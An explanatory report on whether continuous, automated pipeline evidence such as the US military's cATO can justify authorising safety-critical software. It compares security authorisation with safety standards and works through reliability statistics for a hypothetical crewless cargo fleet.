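# Can automated checks justify authorising complex safety-critical systems?

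## The question and the terms it uses

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a railway's signals or an infusion pump. Before such a system enters service, an authorised person has to accept the risk of running it. Traditionally, that person decides once, based on a large body of evidence, and reviews the decision when the design changes. Some authorities now allow software to enter service, and to change while in service, based on evidence that a pipeline produces continuously. A pipeline is the automated chain of tools that builds, tests, scans and releases software. These tools now include AI models that review code, as well as scanners and test suites.

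In a July discussion titled *AI and the virtuous test Oracle*, the researcher Brendan Mahony (2023) asked members of a mailing list for system-safety specialists what they thought of the "big push" to authorise "massively complex critical systems" using "automated [low] assurance techniques" (his brackets). He mentioned the "continuous authority to operate", or cATO. An ordinary authorisation to operate (ATO) is the US government's formal approval for a system to run, given after a security assessment. A continuous one lets an organisation release updates without a new approval each time, provided that it monitors the system continuously.

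Three days later Mahony explained the worry that promoters of cATO seemed to be offering it as a way to bring "intelligent" systems into service, including "whole swathes of 'operator' replacement software", meaning software that does the work of a pilot, a driver or a controller. The idea came from military cybersecurity circles, where safety was "not front and centre". This was an impression, and Mahony asked anyone who knew cATO better to comment. Peter Ladkin (2023), a professor who replied in the same thread, thought cATO concerned only cybersecurity, and probably only information systems. Even if Ladkin is right, any authority that accepts a pipeline's output as grounds for releasing safety-critical software still has to answer this report's question.

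### Who accepts the risk

In the US government, an authorising official decides whether a system may operate. NIST, the US standards institute, defines this person as a senior official or executive who can "formally assume responsibility" for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk to the organisation itself, individuals, other organisations and the nation. It defines authorisation as a management decision to allow operation and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security controls. Signing does not change the risk, but it makes a particular person answerable for it, and NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* gives accountability as the purpose of the step. A pipeline can supply grounds for the decision but cannot make it, because nobody can hold a test result to account.

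These definitions come from security, but authority over safety often lies elsewhere, so an official who may accept a cyber risk does not automatically have the power to accept a risk of death. In US defence, a separate series of instructions determines who may accept safety risks, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to the military's system-safety standard. In the EU, each member state designates an authority to decide on medium-risk drone operations, under the *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

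### Safety and assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and also the work that produces that confidence. It differs from safety, because an aircraft may be safe without any evidence of it, or have a fatal flaw despite many test reports. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes assurance as a compelling case for a system's trustworthiness and adds that it guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety.

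EASA grades the two separately. "Integrity" is how well a safety measure reduces risk, and "assurance" is the degree of certainty that it works that well. Each may be low, medium or high, and the measure's overall grade, its "robustness", is the lower of the two. A parachute with medium integrity but low assurance therefore has low robustness, as does one with low integrity but high assurance.

A system can also pass its tests when its specification is wrong. Dstl separates verification ("did we build the thing right?") from validation ("did we build the right thing?"), and notes that tests usually belong to verification. A collision-avoidance program could pass every test its specification calls for and still fail to avoid gliders, if the people who wrote the specification forgot about them.

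### Low and high assurance

Mahony did not define "low assurance", but a technique can reasonably be called low-assurance if, taken alone, it gives little information about rare dangerous failures. Vulnerability scans and routine test suites both fit, because a scan compares the software with a catalogue of known weaknesses and a test suite runs through situations that its writers thought of. A high-assurance technique supports a strong claim about a whole class of behaviour. An example is a mathematical proof that a component never commands a descent below a set height, whatever its inputs. Whether a technique is low-assurance or high-assurance also depends on the claim it is used to support. A scan may be excellent evidence that a program contains none of the catalogued weaknesses, but almost no evidence that two aircraft will not collide.

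Safety engineers have long matched the rigour of the evidence to the harm at stake. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic protective systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that work continuously, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives a range for SIL 1 of one dangerous failure per 100,000 to 1 million hours, and for SIL 4 of one per 100 million to 1 billion hours. A higher level requires stronger methods as well as a lower failure rate.

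Aviation has its own scale in DO-178C, the main document by which regulators approve airborne software. Developers assign a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. Level A, where failure may cause deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, has 71 objectives. Level B has 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. Suppose the software should order a climb if another aircraft is near *and* closing *and* below. One test with all three conditions true and another with "near" false would produce both outcomes, but the software would still pass both tests if a programmer had mistakenly typed "or" between the last two conditions. Level A requires four tests, one with all the conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. The test in which "closing"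 is false exposes the mistake.

These grades measure effort and method, so meeting all 71 objectives does not demonstrate any particular number of failures per hour. MIL-STD-882E, the military standard, states in a passage quoted by the testing-tool company LDRA that the reliability of software "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". It grades software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has. Smith (2012), in the conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, describes the top control category, "autonomous", as software that commands potentially dangerous hardware with no possibility that anyone or anything else will detect an error and step in. Replacing an operator tends to move software towards that category. If Mahony read the promoters of cATO correctly, they were proposing the lightest evidence for the software that the military's own safety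 standard treats most strictly.

### Three distinctions inside the question

In the phrase "automated [low] assurance techniques", "automated" describes how a check is done, and "low" describes how much confidence it justifies. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined software that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for airliners. They used a computer theorem prover to establish, for a given position and speed of two aircraft, which orders to the pilot could not lead to a near-collision, and then compared those results with the orders the software would give. They found regions where the software was provably safe and others where following it could bring the aircraft dangerously close. The proof and the comparison ran on machines, and few manual reviews could provide as much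 assurance. Manual work can also provide low assurance, for example when a tired engineer skims 2,000 lines of code in a morning.

The terms "continuous" and "one-off" describe when evidence is produced. One-off evidence can be very strong and still become out of date. Dstl points out that tests give confidence in a particular combination of algorithm, data and hardware, and that a change to any of them means testing again. For software that changes weekly, even a strong certificate from January may support little by March. Continuous evidence stays current, but each new piece may be weak.

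Independent verification is checking by people or organisations that did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. Independence does not determine how rigorous a check is, since an outside laboratory may run only a routine scan while the developer's own staff may write a rigorous proof. Standards nonetheless tend to demand more independence as the stakes rise. Under EASA's drone rules, an applicant's own declaration is enough for low assurance, while for high assurance the authority or its delegate verifies the claim.

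The kind of pipeline that troubled Mahony is automated, continuous and normally in-house, and many of its checks provide only weak evidence about rare failures. An official who distrusts it needs to know which of these properties is the problem, because the remedies differ. A stronger technique leaves a conflict of interest in place, and a vulnerability scan run by an outside auditor still provides no information about collisions.

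### Why massive complexity matters

Testing every combination of conditions in a program can take too long to be practical. A program with 50 independent on/off conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, and a machine that tried a million a second would need some 36 years. Ten more conditions would raise that to more than 36,000 years. Jeannin and colleagues faced a similar problem with the ACAS X software, which looks up its advice in two linked tables, one of 698,819 points and the other of 38,053,125. They judged it infeasible to verify each point directly, so they first proved general statements about safe regions.

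Size is a lesser problem than interaction, though. The British engineering institution IET attributes complexity to the nature of the interactions within a system and with its surroundings, however many parts it has. Some behaviour, which engineers call emergent, arises only from these interactions. For example, two aircraft may each carry faultless software that responds to a head-on encounter by climbing, but if both climb, they may still collide. Inspecting either aircraft alone would not reveal this. The risk-management company DNV makes the general point in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that safety is not a property of components, so their reliability is a poor substitute for it. Even the ACAS X proofs do not cover an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system, because Jeannin and colleagues modelled one that flies in a straight line.

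Learned components add a different difficulty. Engineers have trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples, to imitate the large rule table of a drone version of ACAS X. The networks take up about a thousandth of the space. When researchers trained networks on a simplified collision-avoidance policy and searched them with a verification tool, they found thousands of situations in which the networks gave unsafe advice. Collision avoidance is a favourable case, because "do not collide" is a clear requirement and the networks can be compared with the original table. A network that recognises aircraft in camera images has no comparable requirement or table. Its training data, according to Dstl, only "partially expresses requirements", so a tester may have no document that gives the right answer for a strange image.

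SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, starts from the position that traditional tools and techniques cannot adequately analyse the complex systems now in use. An official who rejects a pipeline's evidence because the system is too complex for automated checks therefore has to ask whether a conventional review would have assessed it any better.

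### An example fleet

A hypothetical operator has 200 crewless cargo aircraft. Each flies 2,000 hours a year, so the fleet flies 400,000. The operator updates the collision-avoidance software every week. The authorising official will tolerate one dangerous failure of that software in 10 million flight hours, meaning a failure that could lead to a collision with an aircraft carrying people.

The fleet is invented, but its tolerated failure rate matches a real target in size. EASA aims for fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where aircraft mainly keep themselves apart, chiefly in uncontrolled airspace. Where air traffic control separates them, the target is one per billion, a hundred times stricter. The example's rate measures something different, because it counts software failures, not all of which would end in a collision.

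On the IEC 61508 scale, 1 in 10 million falls on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. For this fleet the bands in the Engineers Ireland table work out as follows:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures across the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 3 months to 2.5 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 2.5 to 25 years |
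| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 25 to 250 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 250 to 2,500 years |

At the tolerated rate, the fleet would have a dangerous failure about once in 25 years, and a single aircraft about once in 5,000 years. This difference is why Dstl bases the amount of assurance on how many systems are in use and for how long, as well as on the risk of each. The weekly updates matter just as much, because each version of the software flies only about 7,700 hours before the next one replaces it.

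The official has to work through the decision in order, because each answer sets the terms for the next. The first step is to define which software, changes and risks the authorisation covers. The next is to settle the safety claim and how much evidence a claim of 1 in 10 million needs. Both must be done before anyone can judge what the pipeline's tests and scanners contribute, what they miss, and whether a small, proven component could keep the rest within safe limits. Somebody must then assemble the evidence into an argument and look for its flaws, and the official must decide which checks need outsiders and what all the checks together establish. Delay also carries risk, since an aircraft waiting for approval of a repair may be flying with the fault. The last step is to set the conditions of service: which updates may go out, what the operator must monitor, and what would ground the fleet.

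## Establish what a continuous authorisation covers

A continuous authorisation rests on an ordinary authorisation to operate (ATO), so its scope depends partly on what that ATO covers. An ATO applies to one system, operated by particular people for a particular mission. A second unit that wants to use the same software for a different mission currently needs a separate ATO, according to *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026).

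Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information systems. NIST's Risk Management Framework divides the work into seven steps, numbered from 0:

- Step 0, prepare: the organisation sets its procedures, roles and tolerance for risk.
- Step 1, categorise: the programme decides how sensitive the system's information is and assigns an impact level.
- Step 2, select: the programme chooses security requirements, called controls, from a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred.
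- Step 3, implement: engineers put the controls in place, such as firewalls, encryption and rules on access, and collect evidence that they have done so.
- Step 4, assess: assessors check that evidence. Carroll found that their methods range from a telephone call to a physical audit.
- Step 5, authorise: the authorising official accepts the remaining risk or refuses it. Contractors may do the assessing, but only the government may accept the risk.
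- Step 6, monitor: the programme tracks changes and reports on the system's security for as long as it runs.

In step 1, the programme starts from the information the system handles, whereas DO-178C starts from the worst effect of a failure. A crewless aircraft might receive correct positions for the traffic around it and still turn the wrong way. That is a dangerous fault, even though nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any information.

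The ordinary process also works badly for systems that change often. An ATO lasts up to three years, and a significant change may have to go back to the official before then, but according to Carroll no rule defines "significant" precisely. A programme manager with an urgent update can release it and argue later that it was minor, or hold it, sometimes for months. The example fleet would release about 156 updates during one three-year ATO.

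### From Kessel Run to the 2022 memo

In April 2018 Lauren Knausenberger, an Air Force authorising official, approved the first arrangement called a cATO, for an Air Force software unit named Kessel Run. The first two applications under it ran on a classified network. Carroll describes the change as authorising the pipeline instead of a snapshot of the software.

Rise8's *History* gives a stricter version of the same events. Bryon Kroger, who led the team and coined the term, later founded Rise8, which promotes its own method of continuous authorisation and so has a stake in how the story is told. By its account, Kessel Run could produce a complete and current set of authorisation documents for every release. Later, Rise8 complains, senior leaders began talking about "certifying the people and the process" instead of the systems, and many organisations gained the right to release continuously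 without doing the underlying work. If Rise8 is right, cATO has referred to two different arrangements. At Kessel Run, each release came with its own evidence, while some later holders asked officials to trust a release because they trusted the team.

The US Department of Defense's February 2022 memo, *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*, set terms for continuous authorisation across the department. An applicant has to demonstrate continuous monitoring of its security controls, "active cyber defense" (the ability to respond to attacks in real time or close to it) and the use of an approved design for DevSecOps, which combines development, security and operations in one largely automated process. DevSecOps has fervent supporters in the US military. Dewi Daniels, director of a software-safety company, who also replied to Mahony, counted 25 uses of the word in one post by the Air Force's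 former chief software engineer.

The memo requires more than Mahony's phrase "[low] assurance techniques" might suggest. It does not count "simply conducting scans and patching" as active cyber defence, so the department considers these too little even for security alone.

The department's chief information security officer (CISO) decides on each application. A cATO has no expiry date. It leaves the underlying ATO in force and changes only what the holder must do to renew it. The department may withdraw a cATO, without necessarily withdrawing the ATO, after poor monitoring results, a bad outside assessment, an incident caused by careless practice or a change in the department's own tolerance for risk.

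### What an applicant has to show

The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* set out the detailed rules in 2024. The applicant is usually a "software factory", an organisation with a shared platform of servers and tools for building software. Assessors review evidence and interview staff, then score the platform, the processes and the teams' skills. An organisation that passes may then assess and deploy its own releases, as long as the releases meet the agreed risk tolerances.

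To apply, the factory needs a current ATO with no "High" or "Very High" findings. It has to demonstrate a working dashboard and give the authorising official real-time access to the results of testing, scanning and monitoring. It also has to describe and demonstrate each "control gate" (a point where the pipeline stops software that fails a check) and explain what opens and closes it.

The factory and the department agree thresholds for automatic alerts. When an alert reveals a problem, the security controls assessor and the service that defends the network investigate it together. If the problem lies outside the agreed thresholds, either may start a review of the cATO, and the CISO may then revoke it. The system can go back to its original ATO if the previous authorising official approves.

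The criteria also require a qualified third party to complete a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in, within 90 days and then every year. The test covers both the development environment and the environment where the software runs. The factory's security assessment plan must include manual code review and independent verification of the evidence, as well as the automated scans. Teams rehearse their response to incidents, including what to do when a control gate closes.

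A cATO therefore includes human checks, but they happen far less often than releases. The department suggests, for example, automated monitoring every hour, minute or second and manual monitoring once a year. It requires manual code review, but not for every release. The example fleet would send out about 52 updates between yearly penetration tests, and automated checks could provide all the evidence for any one of them.

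### Delivery into a weapon system

Most holders of a cATO are supposed to run their software where they build it, inside the factory's own authorised environment. But the department also lets a factory deliver software into a separate environment that has its own ATO, such as a weapon system. The Forge, for example, is a software factory whose products go onto Navy ships, each of which has its own ATO.

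This kind of delivery crosses at least two authorisation boundaries. The parties must agree how software passes from the factory to the ship and how results and feedback return. The department wants the factory's products to enter service "seamlessly" through reciprocity, where one official accepts another's security assessment.

The ship's authorising official is still responsible for the ship, but depends on evidence from a factory that may have tested the software only on cloud servers. Dstl's warning about hardware changes applies here, because a test on a server may show that the code calculates the right course without showing that the ship's older processor finishes the calculation in time.

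### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its Risk Management Framework, as Breaking Defense reported in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025). The construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system enters service. In 2022 the department called a continuous authorisation to operate (cATO) a privilege. Now a "constant ATO posture" is part of one of the construct's ten principles, according to the Department of War's announcement. None of the ten principles mentions safety, which is unsurprising in a framework for cyber risk.

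Carroll judged in August 2026 that it was too early to assess the construct's effects. It seemed likely to help cloud applications most. It was unclear whether the construct would do much for AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, which run partly on hardware in the field.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, does address safety. It classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. Reviewers must look for safety implications and logical errors as well as security weaknesses. Automated evidence does not remove the need for periodic, independent cyber tests by the government. If the example fleet came under this instruction and an AI model wrote its collision-avoidance updates, a person would have to approve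 every update.

Elsewhere the instruction increases the reliance on automated evidence. Programmes must treat testing and scanning as continuous activities, "not final gates", and automate them as far as practical. To avoid repeating assessments unnecessarily, authorising officials "will accept" standard machine-readable evidence from software factories, such as component lists, build records, security scans and runtime data. An official responsible for a weapon system would learn a good deal from this evidence about where an update came from, but little about what it will make the weapon do.

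The department's software requirements must address eight topics, especially for operational technology (systems that control physical equipment). One of these topics is "software safety", but its entry does not specify a tolerable failure rate or a safety standard. Even Carroll, who wants officials to accept one another's ATOs much more readily, would exclude nuclear command systems, next-generation fighter aircraft and nuclear submarines.

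The Army now runs the first check before a supplier has a contract. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026. Suppliers submit code to an Army pipeline, which tests it in near-real time. In *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, hoped a company could log in and get "the green check mark from our pipeline" within minutes. David Wright, an Army software architect, said the aim was to give suppliers quicker feedback, not to lessen the security requirements.

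Harper (2026) reported in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* that in November Chiulli described the check mark as a "first initial vetting". It means that the software is good enough for Army networks. Code that passes moves into a secure environment from which the supplier can sell or distribute it to the Army. Chiulli expected to start adding AI models to the checks in the next quarter, beginning with OpenAI's, and was seeking reciprocity with the other services. A green check mark can support a claim about security on a network but very little about safety, because at that stage nobody may know what the software will control. The same route-planning program could direct a delivery cart around a warehouse or an aircraft over a city.

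### Software Fast Track and FedRAMP 20x

The Pentagon announced Software Fast Track in April 2025 as a quicker way to approve suppliers' software. Under the plan shown in the Department of Defense's slides, *DoD CIO Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), the supplier provides evidence, a third party assesses it, the department approves the software, and continuous monitoring follows. According to *SWIFT to Launch May 1*, a briefing by the law firm PilieroMazza, the evidence could include a certified list of components and an automated analysis of the code. A supplier that met the criteria could receive a provisional authorisation to operate (ATO).

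The department then asked industry for comments. The Department of War's *SWFT RFI Combined Summary* reports that half of the organisations that described their auditing had both internal and external audits. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, respondents also warned that component lists contained too much data to manage without automation, and the department began to consider a central clearinghouse for the lists. Older programmes, some still running code from the 1990s, struggled to meet the verification standards.

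The scheme's current status is unclear. Carroll's August 2026 account of the military reforms does not mention it, and the September instruction contains no procedure for it. An authorising official would be unwise to treat it as an established route.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, is further along. Its more automated scheme, 20x, began in 2025. New rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026, and from 1 January 2027 they will also cover existing certifications and new ones under the older scheme, Rev5. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Services that do not comply when the last grace periods end, on 1 February 2028, will lose their certification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

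Under 20x, providers measure themselves against "key security indicators", one of which is whether the provider persistently reviews the effectiveness of its security training (FedRAMP, *Key Security Indicators*, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification*, a guide by the vendor Bright Defense, says at least one automated check per indicator is expected for a class B certification and at least two for class C. Class C applicants must also supply six months of past results. Each agency still makes its own decision about risk, under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026).

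The operator of the example fleet might use a certified cloud service to store flight records or distribute updates. The certificate would be evidence about the security of that service, but not about how the aircraft behave.

### Ladkin's distinction between security and safety

Ladkin took cATO to concern only cybersecurity, and in his reply to Mahony he asked to be corrected if it extended beyond information technology (IT). By IT he meant systems whose useful output is information, mostly on screens. The international standard for functional safety does not treat such systems as safety-related. The standard mostly concerns control systems, which include collision-avoidance software.

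Ladkin distinguished security weaknesses from safety hazards by how operators deal with them. A security analysis of a large information system finds so many weaknesses that the operator has to live with most of them or stop operating. Safety law in common-law countries, he argued, requires the operator to avoid or mitigate every hazard above the tolerable level of risk. Suppose a scan of the fleet's software finds 300 minor security weaknesses. An official might reasonably accept most of them and ask for repairs over the coming months. But if a hazard analysis finds ten ways the software could steer one of the fleet into an airliner, all above the tolerable level of risk, the operator must avoid or mitigate all ten.

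The 2024 criteria fit this description of security. An applicant may have unresolved weaknesses, as long as none is "High" or "Very High", and the authorising official decides how quickly the factory must deal with new ones. Safety differs less from security in US defence than in Ladkin's account, because separate rules allow certain officials to accept safety risks. But those officials need to know which hazards they are accepting, and a cATO application does not have to list any.

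A factory with a cATO may deliver software to warships and weapons, both of which contain control systems. Ladkin was therefore wrong that cATO applies only to IT, although the department published its criteria only after he wrote. Mahony had rightly doubted the claim, writing that it would be "nice to think" that cATO applied only to IT, if that meant "typewriter and calculator replacement software".

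Ladkin's point about cybersecurity is better supported. The applicant must deliver security plans, a risk assessment report, evidence of incident response and the results of penetration tests. The criteria do not require a hazard analysis or an estimate of the dangerous failure rate. A factory could therefore meet every cATO requirement for a piece of weapon software without showing that the software is safe.

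Other rules may still require that demonstration. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* calls for system safety under MIL-STD-882E, as well as cybersecurity, for autonomous weapons. This requirement still applies under a cATO, which does not speed up the safety work. If the pipeline can release an update every week but safety engineers need a month to analyse one, the programme has to hold updates back, combine them or find a way to analyse them faster. Its managers may also be tempted to count the pipeline's approval as the safety approval, which would be a mistake.

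Security measures can create hazards. The 2024 criteria describe a platform that "automatically kills bad containers", which are packaged programs that run separately from one another. Killing a container on a cloud server may interrupt a service for a few minutes, but on an aircraft it could switch off collision avoidance in flight. Ladkin mentioned shutdown as a remedy when a control system misbehaves. That often works for a machine on a factory floor, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

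### Which safety claims remain

Suppose that the example fleet's operator held a cATO of the 2024 kind. For each weekly update, the official would have this much support:

| Claim about the update | Support from the cATO |
|---|---|
| The aircraft received the code that the factory built, from known components | Direct, from build controls and component lists |
| The code has no serious weakness that is already in the catalogues | Direct, from scans, as of the day of the scan |
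| An attacker cannot send the aircraft false updates | Partial, from monitoring and yearly penetration tests |
| The software gives safe orders in every kind of encounter it may meet | None required |
| The specification covers all relevant traffic, including gliders | None required |
| The new version works safely with the aircraft's sensors and controls | None required |
| Dangerous failures occur less than once in 10 million flight hours | None required |
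| The aircraft stays safe if a security measure stops the software in flight | None required |

The first three claims matter to safety because an attacker who can replace the collision-avoidance software can cause a collision. A factory may choose to test the software's behaviour thoroughly, and the results could support some of the other claims. But the official cannot infer from the cATO that anyone has done this testing.

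An official might limit the cATO to updates that don't change the avoidance logic, such as a repaired encryption library, and send all others for separate safety approval. Someone who knows the aircraft would still have to decide which updates qualify. For example, a new library that took a tenth of a second longer to check each message would delay every position report by that much. Two aircraft closing at 200 metres per second would be 20 metres nearer to each other before the software could react.

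## Work out how much evidence the safety claim needs

The example fleet's tolerated rate is one dangerous failure in 10 million flight hours, but a cATO requires no evidence for it. The official therefore has to determine where that figure comes from and how much testing would support it.

### From "safe enough" to a failure rate

Engineers usually start from the harm a failure could cause and work back to how reliable the software must be. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of an industrial plant. Engineers model the whole plant, estimate how likely each kind of computer failure is to cause an accident, and use this to set the highest failure rate they can accept for the computer.

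For the fleet, suppose the authority will accept one collision with a crewed aircraft per billion flight hours. Suppose also that one dangerous failure in 100 would lead to a collision, because usually no other aircraft is close enough or the other pilot turns away. The software may then fail dangerously at most once per 10 million flight hours. If one failure in ten would lead to a collision, the limit drops to once per 100 million. The estimate of how often failures lead to collisions therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the software.

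A rate per hour suits software that works continuously. For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, engineers use the probability of failure on demand. Collision avoidance has something of both, since it watches all the time but matters mostly when another aircraft comes near. If each aircraft has one close encounter in 100 hours, one failure in 10 million hours corresponds to one in 100,000 encounters. (This leaves out false alarms that steer an aircraft into trouble when nothing was near it.)

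Such low rates are reasonable because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that airliner equipment that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The example fleet would fly 12 million hours in 30 years. At the rate tolerated for it, it would have a 70% chance of at least one dangerous failure and about a 1% chance of a collision over that period.

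Some engineers object to giving software a failure rate, because a program does not wear out and makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, replies that nobody knows when the inputs that trigger a fault will next occur. The fleet's software might fail only when a slower aircraft crosses from the left while descending. It would fail every time this happened, so its failure rate would depend on how often such crossings occur in the traffic.

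Leaving out the software's failure rate can also mislead. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if a single part fails, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, or if the software and its mechanical back-up both fail. The back-up fails at a rate of 1 in 100. Analysts often enter such a low failure rate for the software that it barely affects the total, which makes the single part look like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and its back-up together contribute 1 in 10,000, ten times as much as the single part.

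### How long a clean test has to be

Suppose the software fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). An official who wants 95% confidence makes the test long enough that software at the limit, or worse, would pass no more than 5% of the time. With α standing for that 5%:

e^(−λT) ≤ α, and therefore T ≥ −ln(α) / λ

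For 95% confidence, −ln(α) is about 3, and for 99% it is about 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multiples for each safety integrity level. At 400,000 flight hours a year, the example fleet's waiting times are:

| Claimed limit on dangerous failures | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Fleet time, 95% | Fleet time, 99% |
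|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 7.5 years | 11.5 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 75 years | 115 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 750 years | 1,150 years |

A week between updates without a dangerous failure gives about 7,700 hours of evidence. That supports an upper limit of only about one dangerous failure per 2,600 hours, or three a week across this fleet. The official would need a limit nearly 4,000 times lower.

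These times assume that no dangerous failure occurs during the test. If one occurred and the operator changed nothing, the test for 1 in 10 million would grow from 30 million hours to about 47 million. In practice, engineers would repair the fault, and the hours already run would then have tested a different program.

The 95% means that software worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that it does not by itself mean the software has a 95% chance of being safe enough. That probability also depends on what the official had reason to believe beforehand.

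Stricter targets make the waiting times impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little data for a good estimate.

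### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

Test teams normally repair the faults they find, and the program then fails less often. Engineers use "reliability growth" models to extend that trend and predict a failure rate without waiting to observe it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. A program called A1 failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate by about three-quarters.

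For a program receiving ten inputs a second, the target allowed fewer than three failures in a million billion inputs. To meet it, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one of the experiment's six programs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last such bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Debugging improves reliability more slowly as it goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose average time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds, less than a fourfold gain, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. The example fleet would meet any one such fault about once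 in 110 years. But if its software contained 100 of them, one or another would cause a failure roughly every year, and removing that one would barely change the rate.

A growth model also assumes that the latest repair did no harm. Littlewood regards this as the most serious objection to using such models for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. He thinks only a long run without trouble afterwards gives good grounds for confidence in a repair. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the repair. For the example fleet, the count would restart from zero every week.

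### What prior confidence adds

So far the official has ignored everything known about the software before the test, but Bayesian statistics offers a way to include it. The official starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and adjusts those probabilities as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and gives every possible rate equal weight. After t hours without failure, the weight on each rate λ becomes t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving s more hours, e^(−λs), over those weights gives t / (t + s), which is one half when s equals t. After a week without failure, the example fleet has a 50% chance of another week without failure and about a 2% chance of a year without one.

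An observer with better information does not gain much from a short test either. Suppose someone sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In one case that Littlewood and Strigini worked through, the observer had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

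Few officials could state a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the developers met their goal", and then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developers in the example aim for a hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The ordinary formula requires 275 million. With only 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million.

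In the least favourable prior for a failure-free test, the software has either just met the goal, ε, or just missed the limit, λ. Each clean hour makes the worse rate less likely. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal and c the confidence wanted in the limit, the time needed is approximately:

T = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (λ − ε)

Suppose the fleet's developers aimed for a rate of one dangerous failure per billion hours, and the official is 90% confident that they achieved it. To give the official 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10 million hours, the fleet needs about 7.5 million failure-free hours, which would take 19 years instead of 75. If the official were only 10% confident at the start, it would take 130 years. No amount of failure-free flying would justify claiming a rate lower than the developers' goal, because the official has expressed no belief about lower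 rates.

The 90% needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But establishing that each of the eight systems met a goal of one in a billion would have taken about 3 billion failure-free hours per system. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical source of confidence, a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means.

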